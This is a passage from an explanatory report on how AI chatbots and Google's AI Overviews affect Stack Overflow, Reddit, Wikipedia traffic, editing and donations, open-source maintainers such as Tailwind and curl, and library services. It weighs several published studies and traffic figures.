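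They attribute the difference to social ties. People visit Stack Overflow mainly to get information, which a chatbot can also provide. On Reddit they also come for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot replaces less well. Zhang and Zhu found that Wikipedia contributors wrote less after losing part of their audience, which also suggests that social motives matter.

However, Stack Overflow and Reddit differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. For example, Stack Overflow closes duplicate questions, while many Reddit communities let people repeat questions or ask for opinions. The data also end only four months after ChatGPT's release, although Ibrahim and Zaki later found that Reddit communities for casual curiosity did not decline beyond their existing trend.

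Other evidence from Reddit fits the social explanation less well. Kim and colleagues cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, expert users became less active in some communities with many loyal members, while newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics. If social ties were the main protection, the communities with many loyal members should have held up best.

Subject matter alone does not seem to have protected forums either. Cooking and travel depend heavily on personal experience, yet the Stack Exchange sites on those subjects lost about 40% of their activity, according to SmarterArticles. Some of that loss may predate ChatGPT, but the decline still suggests that Reddit's looser format, social side or much larger audience helped its communities survive.

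### AI Overviews brought more comments to Reddit

Reddit may also have gained readers because Google's AI answers link to it. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its ordinary search links. Google's rules allow AI Overviews to cite Reddit's general-audience communities but not its adult ones, which still appear among the ordinary links. The researchers used the adult communities as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

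The data cover 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in general-audience communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones. The number of commenters rose by 12.4%, so most of the growth came from more people commenting. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest percentage gains.

Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in general-audience communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in adult ones, so more than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from the fall in adult communities. If something unrelated to AI Overviews caused that fall, the estimate is too high.

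Zhang and colleagues found that more people joined existing discussions, but they found no clear change in the number of new posts. Extra comments don't fully replace new posts on a forum whose value lies in answers to new questions.

To test why comments rose, the researchers compared communities built around facts with those built around opinions, advice and personal experience. The experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day each, and the factual ones gained 7.7. The researchers argue that some readers follow the link because a summary can provide a fact but cannot replace a full discussion of other people's experiences. These are absolute increases, so the experience-based communities may have gained more partly because they were busier to begin with.

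The advantage of experience-based communities shrank when Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. Their advantage in comments became slightly negative, and their advantage in the number of commenters fell by 59%. Reddit may therefore benefit only as long as people need to leave Google for the details.

Links from AI Overviews do not help every site. Zhang and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Reddit may do better because Google cites it unusually often. Balami, in *Reddit Gets 7% of Retail AI Overview Citations*, found that Reddit received 7.06% of about 5.4 million citations across 25 retail product categories between April and June 2026, more than any site except YouTube. The count covers only shopping searches and comes from a company that sells marketing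 data, and a citation does not guarantee a visit. CJR, a journalism magazine, reports that Google also sometimes ranks Reddit threads above the original sources they discuss, which takes traffic from news sites.

Social ties or Reddit's looser rules are plausible reasons why its developer communities held up in early 2023. Prominence in AI Overviews cannot explain it, because Google released the feature to all US users only in May 2024, more than a year after that study's data ended. AI citations may have helped the communities later.

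### What people who still ask now receive

People with unusual problems or questions about new software still need programming forums. Kim and colleagues found that experienced answerers were the most likely to ask about new subjects. In the year after ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of the answerers' questions carried a tag that had not existed before, compared with 1.9% for habitual askers. Beginners may also depend on forums. Han and colleagues note that the easy questions that have disappeared traditionally gave beginners a way into technical fields.

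How well a forum serves its remaining users depends on how many answerers left along with the other askers. Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, makes this point with an economic model in which each contributor can handle only one question at a time. Suppose a forum receives 100 questions a week and has 60 people who each answer one. If AI takes 40 of the questions and all 60 answerers stay, every remaining question gets answered. If 40 answerers also leave, only 20 of the remaining 60 questions do.

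At first, answers on Stack Overflow fell at about the same rate as questions. The totals in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* work out to 1.28 answers per question in the year to May 2022 and 1.25 in the year to May 2023. Only half of the second year came after ChatGPT's release, and these averages do not show how many questions went unanswered.

In later data, Du and colleagues found that the median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups of Stack Exchange sites. On the Ethereum site, it nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Harder questions take longer to answer, which could explain part of the increase. But waits also rose on Cooking and Travel, where users probably took fewer of their easy questions to AI, so a shortage of people answering is probably also a cause.

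Askers also seem to rely more on a small group of experienced people. Kim and colleagues studied habitual answerers, who made up only 2.2% of users, and found that the share of their replies that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points when ChatGPT was released. The share of habitual askers' replies that were accepted fell by about two points and kept falling.

Some people who turn to a forum for a human answer may get an AI-written one. Kim and colleagues had an OpenAI model answer a sample of Stack Overflow questions and compared its answers with those users had posted. After ChatGPT's release, answers written by habitual askers became more similar to the model's, while those written by habitual answerers barely changed. The similarity does not prove that anyone copied from a chatbot, since two people can describe the same fix in similar words. But if some did, the people they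 answered had waited for something a chatbot could have given them within seconds.

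## Wikipedia's readers, editors and donors

Wikipedia has lost readers too, though far more slowly than Stack Overflow lost questions. It sells neither advertising nor subscriptions, so it needs readers to donate. Their donations average $11 and provide the vast majority of funding for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind the site (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025).

The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 describes a funnel that narrows from readers to donors and editors. About 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month. About 7.7 million donated in the 2023–24 financial year, or one for every 195 monthly readers. About 273,000 edit in a typical month, or one for every 5,500 readers. The reader figure counts devices, so anyone who uses both a phone and a laptop is counted twice. Still, the share who edit, about 0.02%, agrees with Hill's rough estimate from 2011.

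People usually start editing after they notice a mistake or a gap while reading an article, and many donate after seeing a banner at the top of a page. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, writes in a 2026 essay for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that editors keep going partly because they can see that people read their work. This fits what Zhang and Zhu found during the 2005 block in China.

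According to the Foundation's plan, nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google. Many look up a single fact and leave. AI can easily replace such visits, but these visitors are probably the least likely to edit or donate. An 8% fall in page views might therefore reduce the number of editors and donors by less than 8%, at least at first. The effect could grow, because today's regular editors were once casual readers.

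### The fall in page views

Around May 2025, Wikipedia seemed to be getting unusually many human readers. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation investigated and found bots designed to evade detection. The Foundation updated its detection system and recounted the traffic for March to August. The new counts, announced in October 2025, showed about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024.

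Bots counted as people can easily hide an 8% fall in human page views. If a site had 100 human page views last year and 92 this year, ten views by undetected bots would raise this year's count to 102. Undetected bots could also exaggerate the fall. If they inflated the 2024 counts, human readership fell by less than 8%.

The Foundation named AI search and social platforms as likely causes of the decline, but page counts alone cannot show how much each contributed. More recent figures suggest that the decline has continued. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet*, a July 2026 article, reports that human page views of the English edition were 8% lower in late 2025 than a year earlier. In early 2026, Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reported nearly 15 billion views a month across all languages.

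The Foundation expects further losses. One of its targets is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026 (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

Estimates of Wikipedia's traffic differ more over longer periods. DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, using estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb, finds that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025. ChatGPT was released eight months into that period. In the same data, 36 of 50 information sites lost visits, so the causes were not unique to Wikipedia.

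Henner counts page views across the Foundation's projects and finds a much smaller fall of 9%, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025. The number of internet users rose by 83% over the same nine years. Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and suggests that younger people have moved from searching and reading articles to scrolling through short fragments.

However, the timing fits AI better than Henner allows. If the 8% fall applied to the whole of 2025, the total for 2024 would have been about 192 billion, hardly below the total for 2016. Most of the net loss since 2016 would have come in 2025. But the Foundation has changed how it filters out bots, so totals from different years may not be comparable.

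Researchers at King's College London found no sign that people used Wikipedia less after ChatGPT's release in 2022, but use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it was not. Evidence of a loss is clearer after May 2024, when Google began showing AI Overviews to all its US users.

### English articles compared with German and French ones

The launch of AI Overviews allowed a more direct test, because Google introduced them in the US long before most of Europe, where it did not add them to its standard search until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the US, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe.

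The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with German ones and 530,873 with French ones. The Foundation publishes how many people reach each article from a search engine each month, and the study used these counts from December 2023 to December 2024. The average article received the following number of search visits a month:

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
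|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

All the editions lost search visits, so AI Overviews in the US cannot explain the whole English fall. If the English articles had followed the German pattern, their average would have dropped from 4,222 to about 3,764. It dropped to 3,559, which is 5.45% below that estimate. The same calculation with the French articles puts the English average 4.82% below the estimate.

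Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan obtained these percentages from a difference-in-differences model similar to the one del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used for Stack Overflow. The coefficient *β* measures the extra change in English search visits after the launch. It was −0.0561 in the German comparison, and exp(−0.0561) is about 0.9455, a fall of 5.45%. The model uses visit counts rather than their logarithms, so busy articles count for more and the result describes Wikipedia's total traffic rather than a typical article.

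The researchers averaged the two estimates to get a fall of 5.14%, which they converted into visits. The English articles in the two samples averaged about 1.85 billion search visits a month after the launch, about 100 million fewer than the 1.95 billion or so they would have received without the estimated effect. The samples cover only about 7% of English articles, though probably many of the most visited ones, so the loss for the whole English edition could be larger.

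Search brings in 70% to 80% of Wikipedia's traffic, according to industry estimates the researchers cite. If search visitors read as many pages as everyone else, a 5% fall in search visits would reduce total traffic by about 4%, which is about half the 8% fall the Foundation reported. But the study covers one language in 2024, while the Foundation compared 2025 with 2024, so the two figures cannot show how much of the later fall came from AI Overviews.

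### How firm the 5% estimate is

The study's main assumption is that English search visits would have kept pace with German and French ones if Google had not launched AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no clear downward trend in English visits relative to German and French visits in the five months before the launch. When they pretended the launch had happened in March, they found no significant effect.

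They also calculated how far the languages could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became uncertain. The German comparison still shows a fall if each month's drift is up to 40% of the biggest monthly change before the launch, and the French comparison does if it is up to 35%. The researchers consider the result robust, but the drift could have been larger.

Seasonal habits could cause such a drift, since American and European schools have different holidays. Zhang and Zhu made comparisons with the same months of earlier years, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could not, because their data start in December 2023.

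The estimated decline depends heavily on the comparison language. English search visits fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese ones between May and July 2024, about three times the German and French estimates. The researchers treat this as evidence that visits fell, but not of how much, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience and the comparison covers only three months after the launch.

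### What happens when an AI answer appears

The 5% figure is an average that includes many searches that never showed an AI answer. Most readers of the English edition live outside the US, some people use other search engines, and Google shows AI Overviews for only some searches. If AI Overviews reduced visits from only some searches, the reduction for those searches must have been larger than 5%.

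In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured the effect of AI Overviews on individual searches. Their design resembles McMahon and colleagues' test of Google's fact boxes. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 people in the US to use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

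About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw it clicked on outside websites an average of 0.38 times, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose extension had hidden it. Of these searches, 72% led to no outside click when the AI Overview was shown, compared with 54% when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, which suggests that the extension did not affect their behaviour in other ways.

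The whole reduction came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. The first few ordinary results lost the most clicks. Wikipedia is often among them, so it is probably more exposed than most sites, but the published results do not include separate figures for Wikipedia.

Being cited in the answer does little to offset this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a 2026 analysis of a panel's Google searches, found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Wikipedia is among the most cited sources, yet Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a net loss.

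Agarwal and Sen also asked participants about their experience of searching. Those who had gone two weeks without AI Overviews said they found information just as easily and were just as satisfied. If they are right, Wikipedia is losing visits to a feature that barely helps the people who use it. But a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

The experiment also provides a check on the Wikipedia estimate. If 40% of the English edition's search visits come from the US and 90% of those come through Google, about 36% came from people who could have seen an AI Overview at its launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite outside audits that found AI Overviews on about 18% of Google searches. At that rate, only about 6.5% of search visits were at risk, and AI Overviews would have had to remove almost 80% of them to cause a 5.14% fall. At Agarwal and Sen's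 rate of 42%, about 15% of visits were at risk, and a loss of 34% of them would be enough, which is close to the 38% Agarwal and Sen measured.

It is uncertain how often searches that could lead to Wikipedia produced an AI summary in 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that 60% of searches beginning with words such as "who" or "what" produced one, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Wikipedia answers many questions of the first kind, but people also reach it by typing just a name. Google also extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024, which exposed more English-language readers to them. If the true rate was close to 18%, something besides AI Overviews probably contributed to the 5% fall, such as faster growth in US chatbot use.

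### Google's objections

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals to measure the effect on Wikipedia. Referrals count only people who arrive directly from a search engine, so they miss anyone who sees Wikipedia's name in an AI answer and later opens the site or its app. They also miss the other articles that people would have gone on to read if they had arrived. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that they measured search visits rather than Wikipedia's total traffic.

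Google has also defended AI Overviews more broadly. According to eMarketer's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*, it says that the number of clicks from its search results to websites has stayed about the same from year to year, and that fewer people now click and immediately return. Google also criticised an earlier Pew Research Center study for using an unrepresentative set of searches. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google published no figures to support its claims.

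Even if Google is right about the total, Wikipedia could still be losing visits while other sites gain them. Reddit's growth after the expansion of AI Overviews suggests that the effects vary by site. People might also search more often because AI answers make searching easier, which would offset the drop in clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen tested this and found no difference in the number of searches over two weeks.

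### Editors and new accounts

Published figures do not show that the loss of readers has yet reduced the number of Wikipedia editors. The Foundation's figure for the financial year 2024–25 is 273,000 editors, or about 248,000 without the extra 10% it includes for people who edit without an account. Techdirt, for early 2026, and *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* both give a figure of nearly 250,000. These numbers are too rounded to show a fall of two or three per cent.

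*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports a much larger figure of more than 600,000 people with accounts who made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. Techdirt's definition is almost the same, a named account with at least one edit in a month, so the definitions do not explain the gap. Comparing a number from one series with a number from the other would wrongly suggest a large rise or fall.

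Henner reports that monthly registrations of new accounts fell from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36%. Fewer page views can explain only a small part of this. If registrations had fallen in line with page views, there would still have been about 289,000 a month in 2025. Registrations began falling well before ChatGPT, so AI did not start the decline, though it may have added to it.

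Edits rose by 37% over the same period. Henner concludes that a shrinking group of committed volunteers is doing more of the work. The figures fit that conclusion but do not show who made the additional edits. The Foundation's plan offers some support, warning that new volunteers are not replacing the most active administrators and other trusted users fast enough. Volunteers had raised that problem years earlier.

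*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, by Lyu and colleagues, is still the most direct evidence on AI and editing. It found clearer losses of views than of edits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that the losses were larger among popular, recently created articles. A loss of editing should also appear first in new articles, because they still have gaps that readers can fill. The weak result for edits suggests that any effect of ChatGPT on editing was still small during the study period.

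### Donations

There is no sign yet of a fall in income either, but the evidence is older. The Foundation's plan for 2026–27 still uses the number of donors from 2023–24, a financial year that ended in June 2024, about six weeks after Google launched AI Overviews in the US. That number therefore cannot show whether donations have fallen since then.

The Foundation's spending would not quickly reveal a fall in donations, because a charity with reserves can keep spending for some time. The Foundation also has some income that does not depend on readers. Its paid data service for companies earned $8.3 million last year, about 4% of its $208.6 million budget.

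If the number of readers fell by 8%, the share who donate would have to rise from about 0.51% to 0.56% to keep the same number of donors. The Foundation is trying to do something like this, and Datta lists a target of at least 8% more people signing up for regular donations, along with efforts to bring casual readers back and persuade them to create accounts. Success would protect the Foundation's income for a while but make it harder to see whether AI had reduced donations.

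If donations fall, AI will be only one possible reason. Elon Musk has urged people to stop giving to Wikipedia because of the Foundation's diversity programmes, and other American conservatives accuse the site of political bias. A good test of AI's effect would compare donations from readers who had AI Overviews with donations from similar readers who did not, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did for visits.

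### Crawlers and AI-written text

Losing readers saves Wikipedia very little money, and AI companies have added to its costs by sending crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages. Platformer's *How AI bots are suffocating Wikipedia* reports that crawlers increased the amount of data the site sends out by 50% in a year.

Automated programs of all kinds viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Seets and colleagues. That is about half of Henner's total for human page views.

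Pages can also cost more to serve to crawlers than to human readers. Many people want the same popular articles, so a website can keep copies of them close to its readers. A crawler that tries to download everything also requests obscure pages, which the central servers have to supply each time. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* reports that automated downloading accounts for nearly a third of Wikipedia's most intensive demands on bandwidth. The Foundation began limiting these downloads in spring 2026 but could stop only about 30% of abusive requests.

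Crawler traffic also takes up staff time. Engineers have had to block crawlers case by case, and the Foundation now wants to automate enough of this work to halve the time they spend on it. Datta also describes plans to keep spare capacity for images and other media so that surges in crawler traffic do not interfere with human readers.

People also use AI to write for Wikipedia, which makes more work for its volunteer editors. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article, reports that editors have to spend time checking a huge volume of AI-written text that may contain errors. A chatbot can produce a plausible paragraph with references in seconds, but an editor then has to confirm that each source exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

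Well-meaning newcomers can also cause this work. Wiki Education, whose participants include students writing for Wikipedia as coursework, noticed that more participants were using AI to draft and revise. Its *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* (2026) describes a real risk that invented or unverifiable material would reach the encyclopaedia.

This extra work makes the number of edits a poor guide to Wikipedia's health. If someone adds a paragraph of AI-written text and a volunteer removes it, the total rises by two edits but the article is no better. The volunteer has also spent time they could have used to improve an article or help a newcomer.

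## Open-source projects that lose paying visitors and gain unwanted reports

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, copy and change for free, so its maintainers, who fix bugs and decide which changes to accept, have to earn a living in other ways. Many do the work as part of a job. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as their employees' working time. Other maintainers rely on sponsors, grants or consulting, or sell paid extras. Some earn nothing directly but build a reputation that helps them find work.

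Several of these sources of income depend on people visiting the project's website. A programmer who reads the documentation there may notice a paid product or decide to hire the maintainer. If an AI tool writes the code, the programmer may never open the site.

### Tailwind CSS

Tailwind CSS is a free set of tools for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, earned its money by selling website templates, which programmers found while reading the free documentation.

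On 6 January 2026, Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers. The Decoder reports that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained. According to PPC Land, Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, disclosed the layoffs on GitHub while turning down a request to publish the documentation in a form that AI models could read more easily. Wathan wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. He called the documentation "the only way people find out about our commercial products".

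Fewer visits explain only part of the lost revenue. Visits fell by 40% but revenue fell by 80%, so each remaining visit brought in only about a third as much as before. AI can write much of what a template buyer used to pay for, so people who still read the documentation may have less reason to buy. Tailwind also charged customers once instead of by subscription, as Wathan discussed in Startups For the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, so it constantly needed new ones. Wathan blamed AI for the layoffs, but no comparison with a similar business shows how much of the loss it caused.

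Sponsors came forward after the layoffs became news. In the Taiwanese news column *【Shopify併購】AI掏空開源霸主 賣家官網怎選？*, 張 (2026) reports that several AI companies, including Vercel and Google (through its AI Studio), gave money, but not enough to reverse the fall in commercial revenue. On 9 September 2026, the e-commerce company Shopify announced that it was buying Tailwind Labs for an undisclosed price.

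People who use the free framework have lost nothing so far. The same team maintains it under the same licence, and Wathan (2026) reports in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that it is installed more than 110 million times a week. But Tailwind has stopped selling its paid products to new customers, and 張 warns that online shops may have to replace themes built on those products if updates stop. The framework's future now depends on Shopify continuing to fund it.

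### A model of shrinking returns

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what could happen if Tailwind's experience became common. They study "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it. The agent chooses and combines packages (reusable pieces of code), and the person may not know which ones it used.

In the model, a developer bears the cost of building a package before learning how good it is. Sharing it has a further fixed cost, *τ*, for documentation and upkeep. Each user brings the developer a reward, *π*, which could be money, reputation or a job lead. The developer shares the package if *π* times the number of users is at least *τ*.

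People then choose a package and decide whether to use it directly or through AI. Only direct users reward the maintainer, so if a share *v* of use goes through AI, the average reward falls from *π*₀ to *π*₀ × (1 − *v*). Some packages no longer earn enough for their maintainers to share them. Developers build new software partly from existing packages, so a smaller supply also makes the next package more expensive to build.

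AI also has a benefit in the model, because it makes every package easier to use and so reduces the cost of building new ones. In the short run, only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, so the benefit comes without the loss of reward. In the long run, users stop visiting too. The paper's formulas and preferred values give the following changes when 70% of use goes through AI:

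| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Packages built | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

### How much cheaper AI makes the work

The long-run result depends on AI reducing costs by much less than it reduces maintainers' rewards. At 70% AI use, the cost of building a package falls by only about 12%, enough to offset an 11% fall in the average reward, but the reward falls by 70%.

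The saving is small partly because Koren and colleagues assume that human labour remains essential and its price stays the same, while AI makes existing packages more useful to developers. They also based their estimate of AI's usefulness on experiments in which coding assistants raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%. AI agents now do far more of the work than those assistants did, so the true saving is probably larger.

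With the paper's values, AI makes a given package about 1.5 times as useful to the average user. If it made packages more than about 2.2 times as useful, users would be better off even with 70% fewer packages to choose from.

The model also keeps *τ*, the cost of sharing and maintaining a package, fixed. The number of shared packages is proportional to *π* divided by *τ*, so if AI reduced *τ* by 70% as well, the number would not fall. AI may not reduce upkeep that much, since maintainers have to check what it writes.

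Another important assumption is that all of a maintainer's reward comes from direct users. If people who use AI contributed nothing, developers would keep building as many packages as before only if about 84% of the reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues think most projects fall well short of that, and propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers. But large companies bought more than 69% of open-source services in 2022, and many may keep paying for support even if their programmers never read the documentation.

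The model shows how free software could decline while its use grows, just as Tailwind's business declined while more people used Tailwind. The researchers did not measure whether packages are disappearing, so the model is not evidence that they are.

### The flood of reports to curl

AI can also add to maintainers' work, as it has for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Companies that buy support contracts pay for Stenberg and some colleagues to work on it full time. That income depends less on people reading the documentation than Tailwind's did, but the maintainers still have limited time.

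Until the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. AI made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that did not exist, and maintainers could spend hours checking such a report. Koren and colleagues cite Stenberg's figure that 20% of the security reports in 2025 were worthless AI output.

LWN, a news site about free software, describes what Stenberg tried before ending the bounty. He added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed others publicly, which deterred some but not enough.

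Poor reports almost disappeared that spring, and good ones replaced them. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, states that by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and that around 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Better AI tools were probably the main reason, though ending the payments may have helped. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which curl's policy could not have caused.

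A correct report can take more work than a false one, because maintainers have to fix the vulnerability, find out when it first appeared and publish a warning. They can close a false report once they have shown that it is wrong. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports and considering shorter hours for his health.

Curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes all the key maintainers as overloaded. From 26 October, curl asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that more volunteers could help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws before a fix comes out.

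In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects some readers' advice to ignore anything written with AI, arguing that doing so would leave users exposed to real flaws and break commitments to paying customers. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent.

### What the AI tools found

AI tools have made curl safer. Before May 2026, scans with several of them led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026. The maintainers brought a release forward to fix it. They announced 24 vulnerabilities with that release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 October 2026.

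Curl joined an Anthropic programme that scans open-source projects, and in November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The change suggested in that report would have created the vulnerability it described.

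Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix, but often it was something no user had ever run into. Stenberg may withdraw curl from the programme if the findings remain this trivial. Another 25 reports arrived in early December, and the maintainers put them off until after their next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026.

The number of reports could fall as the old bugs run out. A maintainer of another project, HAProxy, commented on *High-Quality Chaos* that AI was clearing a long backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports afterwards. But reports could also keep coming, because AI tools are improving and new code introduces new bugs.

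### Whether AI brings more contributors

The same tools have brought curl more help. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026, the project had accepted code from a record number of people that year, more than 200. Five newcomers had each made at least ten accepted changes. Stenberg credits AI with giving many people the help and confidence to contribute, although the new public reports also gave them more problems to work on.

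Reviewing these contributions takes up more of Stenberg's time. Some people submit long AI-written explanations, perhaps because they do not understand the change themselves. To keep quality up, curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Still, AI has drawn more people into the project, whereas in Koren and colleagues' model it keeps them away.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests that early ChatGPT also increased programmers' output. It compares programmers in Italy, which banned ChatGPT for four weeks from 31 March 2023, with similar ones in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT remained available. The data cover 88,022 GitHub users over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

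During the ban, Italian users' coding activity on public projects fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group. Novices' activity fell by 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change. The number of new programming languages that people tried fell by 8.4%, but this result is only weakly significant.

Knowledge sharing matters more to maintainers, because it includes reviewing other people's code, reporting bugs and joining discussions. It did not change significantly during Italy's ChatGPT ban. After the ban, it was 9.6% higher than before the ban, relative to the comparison group. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the increase to regained access, which they think freed up time for helping others. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so access alone cannot explain why they shared more afterwards. When the results are broken down by week, the increase is significant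 in only one of the four weeks after the ban.

The coding result is more convincing, but it does not show that shared projects received more help. About 90% of the activity counted was individual code updates, which could include people's work on their own projects. An earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared only the four days before it with the four days after and found no significant overall effect on output. Both studies predate agents that can choose packages and write whole programs, so they cannot test whether vibe coding keeps users away from maintainers.

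### When a maintainer stops

Few packages are widely shared, but many programs may rely on each of those that are. Of 13.4 million JavaScript projects in the data used by Koren and colleagues, only 392,828, or about 3%, have ever been a component of another project. Most people who depend on a widely shared package have never heard of it. For instance, someone whose car or television contains curl has no reason to visit curl's website or pay its maintainers.

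When a maintainer stops, the code remains available and anyone may take over, but someone has to be able and willing. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts internet connections, plan to stop in April 2027. Stenberg doubts that a skilled new team will appear by then, and curl may drop support for the library by that summer. People who use the two together would then have to switch to another encryption library or stay on an old version of curl. Stenberg does not link the maintainers' decision to AI.

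Unmaintained software usually keeps working for a while, but nobody fixes newly discovered flaws, which AI has made easier for attackers to find. A large company can pay someone to repair its own copy, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, but a small business may not know it uses the software.

Maintainers also support people who cannot upgrade to the newest version. For the release due in December 2026, curl's maintainers were adding 43 fixes to three older versions. If they stopped, users of those versions would have to make such fixes themselves or pay someone else to.

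## Libraries between fewer questions and heavier machine traffic

Libraries provide some services that AI can replace and many that it cannot. People can ask a chatbot for a fact, a list of sources or a summary of an article instead of asking a reference librarian, searching a database or opening a research guide (a web page where librarians list good sources on a subject). But a chatbot cannot lend a printed book or provide a desk and an internet connection. It can explain a benefits form, but that is little use to someone who has no computer or needs a person to sit beside them.

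Most visits to public libraries are for something other than a reference question. Averages in *Public Libraries Survey Fiscal Year 2024* (Pelczar, Li and colleagues, 2026) imply that US public libraries received about 870 million visits that year and answered about 145 million questions. Even if people asked each question on a separate visit, about five in six visits would have involved no question.

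Libraries have also been expanding services that AI does not offer. The Public Library Association's *New PLA data reveals public libraries boosted support for food security* (2026) describes growing work on food and health in 2025. Library Journal's *ULC 2024 Library Insights Report Shows Rebounds from Pandemic* reports that room bookings at large urban libraries rose by 52% between 2022 and 2023, while use of library computers fell by 69%. A chatbot cannot replace a computer, so a steep fall in the use of a library service does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

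### Research guides lost visits, and AI sent a few

The University of Ottawa's research guides have had fewer visits since 2022. *From Google to Generative AI*, a talk Lee and Smith gave in January 2026, traced the guides' traffic from January 2016 to December 2025. It also compared where visitors came from in September 2023 and September 2025. Fewer came from Google and Bing in 2025, and more came from AI tools, Reddit and the university's course website.

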